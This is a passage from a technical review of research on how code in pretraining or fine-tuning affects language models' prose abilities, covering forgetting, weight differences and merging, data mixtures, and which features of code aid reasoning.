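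If these trial runs started from Qwen2.5's weights, as the finished models did, training on code alone may have removed nearly all of Qwen2.5's advantage in language. The DeepSeek-Coder model that started from random weights scored 36.4 on MMLU and 53.8 on HellaSwag in Hui and colleagues' tests, only a few points below the all-code version of Qwen. The comparison is rough, because the two companies used different data and Hui and colleagues don't say how long the trial runs lasted.

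Forgetting also depends on the training method. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compares ordinary training, which adjusts every weight, with LoRA, the lighter method behind Goat. It measures forgetting by average accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and a set of school science questions. After 20 billion tokens of code, accuracy was 54.5% with ordinary training and 61.7% with LoRA. With mathematical text, the two methods ended within half a point of each other, at about 61 to 62%. The paper notes that this text is mostly English sentences. Code may therefore cause more forgetting partly because it contains so little ordinary English.

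LoRA forgot less, but it also learned less. *Unlocking Continual Learning Abilities in Language Models* (2024) reports a modified form of LoRA that learned about as much code as the standard form and forgot even less. At least some forgetting therefore seems to be a side effect of how the weights change rather than an unavoidable result of learning to program.

The prose in the training mixture also makes it harder to tell whether the model reuses prose circuits for code. If researchers found Llama 2's circuit for looking up names intact in Code Llama, it might have survived because the model uses it for code, or because training on 35 billion tokens of prose preserved it. Training on code alone would remove the second explanation, except for the effect of the English in comments and names. A prose circuit that survived such training would be a better candidate for reuse.

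CodeGemma 2B would be a good model to test because Google made it by training Gemma 2B further on only code. Google designed it for code completion and published natural-language scores only for the 7-billion-parameter models, so even how this training affected its English is unclear.

### Subtracting one model from another

Subtracting each weight of the base model from its counterpart in the code-specialised model gives the weight difference:

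δ = θ(derivative) − θ(base),

where θ stands for the complete list of a model's weights. Adding δ to the base model produces the derivative exactly. Researchers can also add the differences of two derivatives to their common base, which is one way of merging models:

θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ(δ₁ + δ₂),

where λ controls the strength of the changes. If the merged model has both derivatives' skills, the two sets of changes must be largely compatible.

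Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, tested how much of δ a model needs. Their method, DARE, resets a random share p of the weights to their base-model values and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, about one in ten changes remains, each ten times as large, so their combined effect is the same on average.

Many fine-tuned models kept their performance after losing 90% of the weight changes from fine-tuning, and some of the largest did so after losing 99%. Yu and colleagues then merged models that others had fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B. A merger of an instruction-following model and a mathematics model scored 66% on GSM8K, slightly more than the mathematics model alone, and followed instructions as well as the original instruction-following model. Merging the mathematics model with a code model produced a model that kept its mathematical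 ability but solved only 10% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 24% for the code model alone. Yu and colleagues suspect that the code model was poorly trained, because the instruction-following model was better at programming.

They concluded that fine-tuning mainly unlocks abilities that the base model already has. The success of merging fits that view but doesn't prove it, because a small change could also add something new, and a merged model with both skills could still use different components for each.

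### The distance from Llama 2 to Code Llama

The merging experiments left out a stronger code model, WizardCoder-Python-13B, because its developers had fine-tuned it from Code Llama – Python 13B rather than directly from Llama 2. Code Llama – Python 13B was itself built from Llama 2, with the usual code training and then another 100 billion tokens of mostly Python. Yu and colleagues could therefore measure WizardCoder's distance from both Code Llama – Python 13B and Llama 2.

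| WizardCoder compared with | Typical size of a weight difference |
|---|---|
| Code Llama – Python 13B | Usually below 0.0002 |
| Llama 2 13B | Often above 0.01 |

The figures differ by a factor of at least 50, so nearly all the distance from Llama 2 comes from the continued pretraining. The other models Yu and colleagues examined were only fine-tuned from Llama 2, and they mostly stayed within 0.002 of it. One likely reason for the large change, besides the amount of data, is that Rozière and colleagues did not reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Developers normally lower it when they train a finished model further, but Code Llama performed best with the rate used for Llama 2.

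When Yu and colleagues treated Llama 2 as the base and discarded 10% of WizardCoder's changes, its HumanEval score fell from 63% to 0. Llama 2 13B itself solves 20% of these problems, according to Rozière and colleagues, so moving WizardCoder part of the way back towards Llama 2 produced a model worse than either. The procedure must have broken something the two models had in common, or disrupted the way their parts work together. The drop therefore doesn't show that code training rebuilt the model so thoroughly that it needed almost every change.

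The arithmetic of DARE suggests why. A change of size d becomes 0 with probability p and d/(1 − p) otherwise. The average is still d, but the result now varies randomly, with a standard deviation of

d × √(p / (1 − p)).

Discarding 90% of changes of size 0.0002 adds noise of 0.0006 to each weight, while discarding 10% of changes of size 0.01 adds about 0.0033, more than five times as much. The collapse therefore shows that the weights had moved a long way, but it is weak evidence of how many of the changes the model needed.

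Borodin and colleagues undid many of the changes to attention heads without measurable loss, but they chose which heads to restore by importance, whereas DARE removes changes at random across the whole model and enlarges those that remain. Borodin and colleagues' study also comes closest to measuring where in the model code training matters, though it covers only the attention heads, not the feed-forward layers.

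### Large changes and lower scores

The size of a weight change is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changed. Code Llama – Python 13B solves 43% of the HumanEval problems, 23 points more than Llama 2 13B. Fine-tuning the Python model into WizardCoder added another 20 points, with weight changes at least 50 times smaller than those between Llama 2 and the Python model. The scores come from different reports and may not be exactly comparable, but the two gains are clearly similar in size.

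Large changes can even have no effect at all. An attention head decides how much weight to give an earlier token by multiplying two vectors:

score = (Q x) · (K y),

where x is the residual stream at the current token, y is the residual stream at the earlier one, and Q and K are tables of weights. If training doubled every weight in Q and halved every weight in K, the score would be exactly the same. A comparison of weights would report a huge change in a head that still did precisely what it did before. Real training is unlikely to produce such a tidy example, but part of the distance between Llama 2 and Code Llama could be of this harmless kind.

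Small weight changes can also have a large effect if they point in the same direction. If a neuron adds up 5,000 inputs of size 1, raising each weight by only 0.0002 would raise the total by 1. Yu and colleagues found that keeping only the largest changes usually worked worse than keeping a random selection, so the small ones must matter too. A list of the weights that moved most would therefore be an unreliable guide to where a new skill is located.

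Lower scores on language tests are just as hard to interpret. MMLU mostly tests knowledge of subjects such as law and history, and a model could forget many facts while its circuit for looking up a name in the text stayed intact. The large drops in the all-code version of Qwen may reflect lost knowledge more than lost mechanisms. None of the tests in these reports isolates lookup as the boxes task does, and most of the code-specialised models in Kim and colleagues' study improved on that task.

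A lower score on a lookup task wouldn't show that the circuit had gone, because other components might be interfering with it, for example by making the model predict code where a story should continue. Something similar happened in Llama-7B, which became better at finding objects when Prakash and colleagues disabled most of the heads outside the circuit for that task. A model could also keep its old score even if new components had replaced the circuit.

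One way to distinguish these cases would be to test the base model's circuit by itself in the code-trained model, as Prakash and colleagues did with their fine-tuned models. Gemma 2B and CodeGemma 2B would be especially useful because CodeGemma 2B's further training included no prose that could have helped preserve the circuit. If the circuit failed in CodeGemma 2B, the failure would be harder to explain, because Google also trained that model to fill in gaps, which could have altered the circuit too.

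## How the amount and timing of code data affect reasoning in prose

Comparing Llama 2 with Code Llama shows the effect of one very large amount of code, added after the model had learned from prose. It can't show whether a smaller amount would have been better for the model's English, or whether the code should have come earlier. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) make this point in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*

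Researchers have to train their own models to vary the amount and timing of code, and the cost keeps most of these models small. Nearly all the experiments use mixed pretraining, in which a model starts from random weights and learns prose and code together. These experiments can show whether what a model learns from code helps it with prose, but not what happens to existing prose circuits when a model is later trained on code.

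### The conjecture about GPT-3.5

In December 2022, Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot published an essay on where the abilities of OpenAI's GPT models came from. According to Petty and colleagues, the essay suggested that training on code was at least partly responsible for the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, particularly in complex reasoning, using information from much earlier in a text, and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

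*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier evidence that training on code improves reasoning, which was circumstantial. The original GPT-3 had no code training and could not do chain-of-thought reasoning, while Google's PaLM, trained on 5% code, could. In a large comparison of existing models, one that OpenAI had trained on code also reasoned better than the models trained on natural language. But these models also differed in size and amount of training data, and their developers had not published all the details. Kim and Schuster faced the same problem when they compared GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the boxes task. Petty and colleagues cite another comparison of existing models that found no benefit from code on tasks taken from cognitive psychology.

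### Code in pretraining and in instruction tuning

Ma and colleagues tested the conjecture with PanGu, a family of Chinese models trained on natural language. They used mixed pretraining to train a new model, CodePanGu, from random weights on about 100 gigabytes of similar text and 50 gigabytes of Python. CodePanGu had 2.6 billion parameters, the same number as the smaller PanGu.

| Test | PanGu 2.6B | PanGu 13B | CodePanGu 2.6B |
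|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4% | 45.5% | 40.9% |
| Chinese law examination | 27.0% | 27.0% | 28.7% |
| Science questions | 45.9% | 45.2% | 46.1% |
| Analogies | 32.2% | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| Judging whether code answers a question | 47.0% | 46.9% | 50.5% |

CodePanGu scored higher than the PanGu model of the same size on every test, and higher than the much larger PanGu model on every test except logic, but most of the gains are small. Every logic score in the paper is a multiple of 1/22, so the test probably had only 22 questions, and CodePanGu's lead over the same-size PanGu would be a single extra correct answer. On the science questions, the difference was 0.13 points.

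The total amount of data also differed. Petty and colleagues point out that CodePanGu trained on about 42 billion tokens and PanGu on about 26.5 billion, and that the models had different numbers of attention heads and slightly different optimiser settings. CodePanGu's tokeniser had a vocabulary of about 130,000 entries, and PanGu's had 40,000. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of code from the effect of more training.

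There was little sign that code data especially helped chain-of-thought reasoning. When Ma and colleagues included the reasoning steps in the prompt, CodePanGu's lead over the smaller PanGu grew from 0.1 to 1.5 points on science but shrank from 3.9 to 3.3 points on analogies. The models only had to read these steps, whereas the conjecture about GPT-3.5 concerned models that write their own.

Ma and colleagues also tried adding code during instruction tuning. They fine-tuned the PanGu models on about 250,000 natural-language instructions, with or without another 150,000 about code. The code instructions clearly improved programming, but their effect on other reasoning was inconsistent. Accuracy on analogies fell from 30.5% to 28.7% in the 2.6-billion-parameter model but rose from 26.3% to 27.5% in the 13-billion-parameter model. Ma and colleagues conclude that code helps general reasoning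 more when it is part of pretraining.

The paper's own results weaken this conclusion. After instruction tuning, the model with code at both stages scored 41.9% on science and 27.2% on analogies, while the model of the same size with no code at either stage scored 44.5% and 30.5%. CodePanGu had therefore lost any advantage it gained on these two tests in pretraining.

Models trained with code also scored much lower on DuReader, a reading test in which the model answers questions about a passage. The score, which measures how closely the model's answer matches the right words, fell from 15.3 to 8.7 with code in pretraining and from 34.9 to 25.1 with code in instruction tuning. DuReader is the test in the study most similar to looking up what a box contains. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned the two kinds of data thoroughly and confused them. Without instruction tuning,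 both models gave exactly the right words less than 1% of the time, so part of the problem may have been the form of their answers rather than a failure to find them. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) described the effect of code on such tasks as mostly harmless. The published version has the same figures but warns that code may hurt performance on these tasks.

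### Replacing prose with code

If the total amount of data is fixed, every token of code replaces a token of prose. Code can then improve how a model handles prose only if the model learns more from the code than it would have learned from the missing prose.

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 470 million parameters from random weights, each on 200 billion tokens, with the share of code ranging from 0 to 100%. They tested natural-language reasoning on 11 benchmarks, which include answering questions, completing sentences and working out what a pronoun refers to. They report all results as relative changes, so a gain of 4% would raise a score of 50 to 52.

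Reasoning was best with 25% code, 3.4% above the model trained without code. The model with 25% code had seen 150 billion tokens of prose instead of 200 billion, so the code evidently helped reasoning more than the prose it replaced. Reasoning stayed at about this level up to 75% code, then fell sharply, and the model trained only on code scored 18.3% below the one trained without it. World knowledge declined even with the smallest share of code, by 3.4% with 25% code, 31% with 75%, and 86% with code alone.

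Petty and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 374-million-parameter models, also in mixed pretraining. They fixed the total at 132 billion tokens and varied the share of code from 0 to 90%. To separate the effects of code from the effects of seeing less prose, they ran a second version that kept the prose at 132 billion tokens and added varying amounts of code, up to half of a 264-billion-token total. For each amount of added code, they also trained a model on the same amount of extra prose instead.

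For each task, they fitted a straight line to the scores. The table gives each line's slope as the predicted change in percentage points between no code and 100% code. For the models with added code, the share of code went only up to 50%, so the changes within that range are about half as large as the values in the second and third columns.

| Task | Code replaces prose | Code added to prose | Extra prose added instead |
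|---|---|---|---|
| English to formal notation, known phrases in new positions | +14.7 | +16.5 | −4.8 |
| English to formal notation, known words in new roles | +1.4 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| Active sentences to passive ones | −41.6 | −26.3 | −19.3 |
| Five-digit arithmetic | +12.1 | +39.7 | – |
| General knowledge | −8.4 | −9.7 | – |
| Reasoning about fantasy situations | −4.7 | −6.2 | – |
| Finding the meaning that related words share | −9.3 | −4.9 | – |
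| Working out what an indirect answer implies | −1.3 | +0.6 | – |

The first two rows come from COGS-vf, a test in which the model reads a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" and must write something like `eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = cake(on = bed))`. In the harder version, the model has seen phrases like "on the bed" attached only to objects and must now handle one attached to the subject. Code helped with the harder version and extra prose did not, which is good evidence that the benefit came from code and not from more training in general. In the easier version, extra prose helped just as much as code.

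The models had become better at working out which words fill which roles. Because the notation looks a lot like code, Petty and colleagues also checked whether the models had become better at closing brackets, and found that code had almost no effect on whether the brackets balanced. More code made the models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, a task that also requires rearranging the parts of a sentence but has English as both input and output.

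Arithmetic improved in both versions of the experiment, with larger gains for longer numbers. When code replaced prose, performance peaked at 40 to 50% code. The slope was much steeper when code was added without removing prose, but this may partly reflect the larger total amount of training, since the published slopes for arithmetic include no comparison with extra prose.

Petty and colleagues also measured the effect of code across the non-programming tasks in BIG-bench, a collection of 204 varied tasks. They compared the real slopes with slopes calculated after shuffling the shares of code at random. On multiple-choice tasks, with the total amount of training data fixed, the real slopes varied more than chance would explain, and the top quarter were higher than the top quarter of the shuffled slopes. The average slope was not significantly different. This test supports the conclusion that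 code helps a good deal with some tasks and hurts others, which is narrower than the paper's claim that code helps overall.

### The best share of code

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) analysed 92 existing open models with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. All were pretrained from scratch, which excludes models like Code Llama, so the results concern mixed pretraining. Liu and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict benchmark scores from each model's size, amount of training data, architecture and data mixture, then measured how much each of these features changed the predictions.

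Apart from scale, the share of code in the training data was one of the most important features. Above about 20 to 25%, more code was associated with higher scores on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but lower scores on language tests such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Liu and colleagues put the best compromise at 15 to 25% code for a model that has to be good at both programming and language. For language tests alone, the best share was about 8%.

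An analysis of existing models can't control for every difference between them. A developer who uses 60% code, for example, is probably building a programming tool and may make other choices that affect the model's English. Liu and colleagues therefore trained several 460-million-parameter models with different shares of code, and the results largely agreed with the predictions. But each run covered only 10 billion tokens, and they had planned the learning rate for 100 billion.

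The 8% figure doesn't contradict Aryabumi and colleagues' result, because they tested no share of code between 0 and 25%. Their best model may have been the one whose share was closest to a lower optimum.

In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), Fan, Paparas and colleagues compared pretraining mixtures containing 25%, 35% and 45% code. They combined each share of code with three collections of web text, making nine mixtures, and trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on them. For each model size, every mixture contained the same total amount of data. They calculated the correlation between the share of code and the score on each test.

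In the larger model, scores on physical common sense fell as the share of code rose. The correlation was −0.77 for PIQA, which asks how to do things with everyday objects, and even more negative for HellaSwag. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because code contains few descriptions of the physical world. Scores rose with the share of code on questions about social situations (a correlation of 0.51) and on yes-or-no questions about short passages (0.35). After instruction tuning, the larger model's scores on science questions also rose with the share of code (0.73).

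The losses are more convincing than the gains. With nine mixtures, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and the correlations for the social and yes-or-no questions are smaller than that. A correlation also doesn't show how many points a model gained or lost.

A more basic problem with the design is that the rest of the data changed along with the code. As code rose from 25% to 45%, web text fell by twice as much, from 65% to 25%, and curated material such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and books rose from 10% to 30%. HellaSwag scores may have fallen mainly because there was less everyday web text, and science scores may have benefited from the additional papers. Still, Liu and colleagues also found that HellaSwag scores fell as the share of code rose, and Hui and colleagues' version of Qwen trained only on code did much worse on it than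 the versions trained on mixtures.

Developers of general models have also begun training on more code. Aryabumi and colleagues report that code made up 4.5% of the training data for Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. If the share was the same for Llama 3.1, about 2.6 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens were code, roughly five times Code Llama's total.

### Learning from code before prose

Aryabumi and colleagues' study is the only one of these that took finished models and continued pretraining them on a different mixture. It trained them on code first and prose afterwards, the opposite order to Code Llama. The models again had 470 million parameters. In the second stage, 10% of the data was still code, to avoid too abrupt a change.

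| Model | First stage | Second stage | Reasoning compared with text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 400 billion tokens of text | none | – |
| Balanced | 400 billion tokens, half of them code | none | +3.2% |
| Balanced, then text | Half code, half text | 200 billion tokens, mostly text | +8.2% |
| Code, then text | 200 billion tokens of code | 200 billion tokens, mostly text | +8.8% |

The model that started with code was trained on only about 180 billion tokens of prose, less than half as many as the text-only model, but still reasoned better in prose. It must have learned something from code that remained useful after the data changed. On world knowledge, the balanced model that continued on text did best, scoring 4.1% above the text-only model. The model that started with code scored about 14% below the text-only model, according to the same figures.

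The paper's table implies that the two-stage models beat the balanced one by about 5% on reasoning, but elsewhere the paper reports leads of 2.9% and 2.3%. The models rank in the same order either way, as did the versions with 2.8 billion parameters.

The experiment lacks a model trained on text in both stages, so some of the gain could come from training in two stages rather than from code. It also lacks a model trained first on prose and then on code. Such a model would have been a small counterpart of Code Llama with the same total training as a text-only model. Kim and colleagues' comparison of released models did not control for the amount of training in this way.

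Aryabumi and colleagues came closest to adding code late when they included it in the cooldown, a short final stage in which developers use their best data and lower the learning rate towards zero. They took the balanced model that had continued training on text and trained it on another 40 billion tokens. With 20% code, reasoning improved by 3.6% and world knowledge by 10.1%. Without code, reasoning didn't improve and world knowledge rose by 3.1%.

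Code is an unlikely source of facts about the world, and in the experiment with fixed totals, more code led to less knowledge. The late code may instead have helped the model use what it already knew, since the knowledge tests also require understanding a question and finding the answer. This model had already learned from a lot of code, so the cooldown probably refreshed or refined earlier skills. The result doesn't show how code affects a model that has seen very little of it.

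It is unclear whether these results apply to large models. According to VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks*, Aryabumi and colleagues could not test very large models because of the cost, but they expect the pattern to hold because it was the same at both sizes they tested. Fan and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation with code was slightly positive (0.12) in their smaller model and clearly negative (−0.68) in the larger one.

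### Shared resources and competition

Replacing some of a model's prose training data with code, while keeping the total fixed, can improve its performance on prose tasks. This is evidence that code and prose share resources, because the replacement could not help if the model handled the two with entirely separate machinery. The best examples are the reasoning scores of the model with 25% code and of the model that started with code, and the gains in translating English into formal notation. Ma and colleagues' gains are weaker evidence because CodePanGu had more training overall.

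Code and prose can share resources in a model without sharing a circuit, and none of these studies examined the models' internals to identify what was shared.

The losses have at least two possible explanations. A model that trains on more code may see less prose, or code and prose may compete for a limited number of weights. Petty and colleagues' second experiment helps to separate these because every model in it saw the same amount of prose, so any losses caused only by seeing less prose should have disappeared. The losses on general knowledge and fantasy situations were at least as steep as before, so something else must be responsible for them. The losses on passive sentences and related words were roughly a third to a half less steep, which suggests that seeing less prose was part of the problem. But extra prose also made the models worse at passive sentences, so some of that loss has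 nothing to do with code.

The few results on model size don't show that competition for capacity matters less in larger models, even though they have more room for both kinds of text. In Aryabumi and colleagues' study, the models that finished on text had a larger advantage in reasoning over the balanced model at 2.8 billion parameters than at 470 million. If the balanced model had simply run out of room, the advantage should have shrunk. Another possibility is that the proportions themselves matter. When code makes up half of every batch, it drives half of each update to the weights, even if the model eventually sees just as much prose. Petty and colleagues suggest that a smaller share of natural language may weaken tendencies that help a model with grammar and meaning.

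If training on code interferes with prose, the two must share some of the model's components. But worse performance on prose doesn't show that code training repurposed a prose circuit, because separate circuits that overlap in a few places could cause the same loss.

Continued pretraining on code resembles Petty and colleagues' second experiment in one respect, because the code is added to the prose the base model has already seen. This suggests that code-specialised models should improve on tasks with a strict structure but lose some knowledge and grammatical ability. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with the predicted improvement, since their boxes task, like the translation into formal notation, requires an answer in a rigid format.

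## Which features of code carry over to reasoning in prose

A typical source file has loops and conditions laid out under strict rules, names that a programmer has chosen, and comments in English. A page from a programming forum may contain more explanation than code. Any of these could improve a model's reasoning in prose, and what probably changed inside the model depends on which one does. If structure alone is enough, the model must have learned something abstract from programs that also works on English, which makes shared machinery plausible. If the gain comes from comments and explanations, a simpler account is that the model got better at prose because it was trained on more prose about reasoning.

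Most research on this question varies the training data and measures test scores, so it can provide evidence for one account of the mechanism but can't identify the components involved.

### Altering the structure or the meaning of code

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on 120,000 programming tasks with solutions in ten languages. They then repeated the training with the solutions altered in one of 13 ways. Five alterations are structural and change the code's layout or form. The other eight are semantic and change words that carry meaning. The table shows what the main alterations would do to a line that sets a bus fare.

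| Alteration | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | `if age < 12: fare = 2  # child fare` |
| Remove all spaces | Structural | `ifage<12:fare=2#childfare` |
| Rewrite as pseudocode | Structural | `IF age is below 12 THEN set fare to 2` |
| Draw a flowchart in text | Structural | `{Under 12?} --> [Fare is 2]` |
| Translate into an invented language | Structural | `vop nim < 12: dar = 2  # child fare` |
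| Rewrite as numbered steps in prose | Structural | 1. If the age is below 12, set the fare to 2. |
| Rename variables | Semantic | `if var_0 < 12: var_1 = 2  # child fare` |
| Replace keywords with nonsense | Semantic | `quux age < 12: fare = 2  # child fare` |
| Write absurd comments | Semantic | `if age < 12: fare = 2  # stir the soup` |

Waheed and colleagues tested 14 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on common sense, science, logic, mathematics and programming. They also compared unaltered code with 120,000 ordinary instructions in prose, a half-and-half mixture, and no fine-tuning. Training on code or on the mixture gave the best result for all the code-writing tasks, 86% of the tasks in mathematics and code comprehension, and 64% of the natural-language tasks. The benefit for natural language is modest, since two of the four options include code and chance would produce about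 50%.

Nearly every alteration lowered performance. Structural alterations did more damage than semantic ones, especially in mathematics and programming, and the difference was clearer in larger models. However, the effects of structural alterations varied widely. On tasks other than writing code, pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code and sometimes better, while numbered steps in prose generally did worst. An explicit layout of the procedure therefore seems to help, even without the exact syntax of a programming language.

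The numbered steps are evidence against the idea that code helps only because of the English around it. They describe the same procedure as the code, in the same order and entirely in English, yet they were the least useful version. Models also did surprisingly well after training on code with misleading comments. But the steps explain only how to write the program, not why it works, so they are a poor substitute for a good explanation. The original solutions also had few comments, so removing or falsifying them could do little harm.

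Every example still began with a task in English, and all these models had seen code during pretraining. A model that already knows Python may be able to work out what a damaged program does, and might learn less from such programs if it had not seen intact ones first. Renaming variables also reduces the variety of names, which Li and Webb found important for binding, but Waheed and colleagues did not test variable binding or entity tracking.

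The programming language also made some difference. Python often gave the best results on natural-language tasks, while Java and Rust were often among the best for mathematics. Waheed and colleagues suggest that Python helps because it looks more like English. This agrees with Diera and colleagues' finding that models represent scripting languages more like English than other programming languages.

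### How complex the programs are

If the structure of programs is useful, programs with more structure might teach more. Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Code Is Equal*, tested this with cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a program. For a single function, it is the number of decisions plus one. Here is an example with three lines:

```python
def fare(age):
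    if age < 12: return 2
    return 4
```

The function has one decision and two routes, so its complexity is 2. Without the `if` it would be 1, and another `if` for pensioners would raise it to 3.

Twist and colleagues built two collections of programs in Python, JavaScript and Java. One contains simple and complicated solutions to the same problems, while complexity in the other varies because the problems differ. They divided each collection into five levels of complexity, with 8,087 examples per level, and added a mixed set of the same size. They fine-tuned six models on each set and, for comparison, on the same number of ordinary chat conversations. The table gives average accuracy on six tests, mostly of mathematics and science, calculated from the published scores.

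| Model and collection | Chat only | Simplest | Low | Middle | High | Most complex | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, same problems | 36.3 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, different problems | 36.3 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 39.4 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same problems | 30.3 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 34.1 | 33.9 | 33.2 | 33.3 |
| Mistral 7B, same problems | 3.7 | 14.9 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 13.9 | 11.7 |

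Twist and colleagues conclude that code of intermediate complexity usually improves reasoning most, but that the best level depends on the model. The Qwen models did best with an average complexity of about 10, which is a low level in the first collection and the highest in the second. The Llama models often became less accurate as complexity rose. Mistral, by contrast, did best with the simplest and the most complex programs.

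The evidence for a best level is weaker than it sounds. In the first and third rows, all the sets of programs are within about a point of each other. Twist and colleagues also emphasise that at least one level beat the mixed set in 20 of 24 comparisons, or 83%. But each comparison had five levels and only one mixed set. If all six sets were equally good, the mixed set would come first by chance in one comparison out of six, so at least one level would beat it in 20 of 24 on average.

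Mistral's results may reflect the format of its answers more than its reasoning. After fine-tuning on chat, it scored 5% on GSM8K, the set of maths word problems, and 0% on a test of arithmetic. Scores that low suggest the marking program often couldn't find the answer. The larger gap between chat and code in the other models is also hard to interpret. The comparison doesn't show how the models scored before fine-tuning, so the code may have improved them or the chat may have made them worse.

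Code can also be divided by the kind of computation it performs. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How code helps different tasks?*, sorted Python solutions into ten categories, such as sorting, text processing and dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. They fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models on 1,706 examples from each category and on a balanced mixture. The mixture raised the average score on five question-answering tests in every model, by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Mathematics scores improved in four of the six models and programming scores in only three.

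No category was best for everything. Training on dynamic programming examples lowered one model's score on medium-difficulty mathematics by 2.9 points and raised another's by 1.9. All ten categories still raised the average question-answering score in all six models. If a particular computation were responsible, some categories should have produced no gain. The gain may come from something all the examples share, such as step-by-step structure, or from a change in how the models choose answers. In a separate check with one training run per setting, 15 of the 60 gains disappeared when Yu and colleagues left out two multiple-choice science tests. They consider the mechanism unresolved, and they did not compare the results with fine-tuning on prose.

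Yu and colleagues trained only small additions to the attention heads and left the feed-forward layers unchanged, so adjusting how existing heads work was enough to produce these gains. But 107 training steps would hardly have been enough to build extensive new machinery anyway.

### Programs with and without explanations

Fine-tuning can't show what a model would have learned without code in the first place. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, trained models from random weights on a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens. Unlike most earlier studies, theirs separates standalone programs from code mixed with text:

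- **Code** consists of executable functions and scripts, mainly from GitHub, without comments or surrounding explanations.
- **Code-NL** (the NL stands for natural language) consists of notebooks, question-and-answer pages, Markdown documents and similar material. Much of it applies code to problems in mathematics, finance or science, alongside explanations.

The other five categories are web text, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. Zhao and colleagues compared models trained on all the data with models trained without the standalone programs. They kept the total number of tokens the same by using proportionally more of all the other data. Both sets of models were trained on the mixed material.

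As expected, removing the programs made one of the smaller models worse at programming, cutting the share of HumanEval problems it solved from 47% to 18%. But the programs didn't improve reasoning in general. In the main model, including them lowered scores on the common-sense tests PIQA and HellaSwag by about 2% in relative terms, consistent with Fan and colleagues' findings. Average performance in mathematics was 14% lower with programs. GSM8K scores barely changed, but scores fell by 23% on MATH, a harder test, and by 47% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

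Zhao and colleagues trained smaller models as a check, and these only partly confirmed the result. Each cell below gives the score with programs, then the score without them. The last two models are dense transformers, which use all their weights on every token.

| Model | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | All mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 | 36.2 / 38.5 |
| 16 experts | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 31.6 / 32.9 |
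| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 45.1 / 46.6 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 | 20.1 / 25.1 |

All four models did better on MATH500 and on mathematics overall when trained without programs. On OlympiadBench, all four did better with programs, the reverse of the main model's result. The general drop in mathematics performance from including programs is therefore well supported, but the claim that the drop is greatest on the hardest problems is not. Part of the drop comes from the experiment's design, because removing the programs made room for more mathematics, which gave the models trained without programs more practice.

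Zhao and colleagues infer that earlier studies saw gains in reasoning because they counted mixed material as code. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, included Markdown, CSS and HTML. The explanation is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues' experiment doesn't test it directly, because they didn't remove the mixed material while keeping the programs.

*KG2Code* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions from a database of facts by writing commented code, offers weak evidence in the same direction. A version trained on only the code scored 64.4 on the main accuracy measure, while one trained on only the comments scored 73.2. The comments in this system contain reasoning, which may be why removing them mattered more than in Waheed and colleagues' experiments. But the two versions produced their answers in different ways, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

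### Mathematics that looks like code

Zhao and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence that structure matters. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish 200,000 code samples from 200,000 samples of other text, then used it to search their mathematical data for passages that resembled code. The passages it chose, which the researchers call cognitive scaffolds, had far more indentation, more symbols and more explicit steps than ordinary mathematical text, though they were not programs.

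The researchers then replaced some of the ordinary mathematics in the corpus with these passages, keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. Average performance in mathematics rose by a relative 18%, with gains of 23% on MATH and 48% on OlympiadBench. Performance on GSM8K fell by 6%, perhaps because its problems are easy enough to solve without such explicit steps, and programming performance fell by only about 1%.

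A model can therefore benefit from code-like organisation in text that contains no code. However, the selected passages were about five times as long as the comparison text and probably contained more complete solutions. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from layout rather than better explanations.

The study also looked inside the models. The main ones are mixture-of-experts models, which replace a feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and use a router to choose a few experts for each token. When Zhao and colleagues removed the programs from training, the router's choices changed greatly for code and to some extent for mathematics. Training on programs seems to give code its own pattern of experts, though not one fully independent of mathematics. This is consistent with partly separate machinery, but it shows only which experts the model uses, not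 what they do. Also, as in other mixed pretraining, the models learned code and prose together, so there were no finished prose circuits for code to reuse.

### Structure without any meaning

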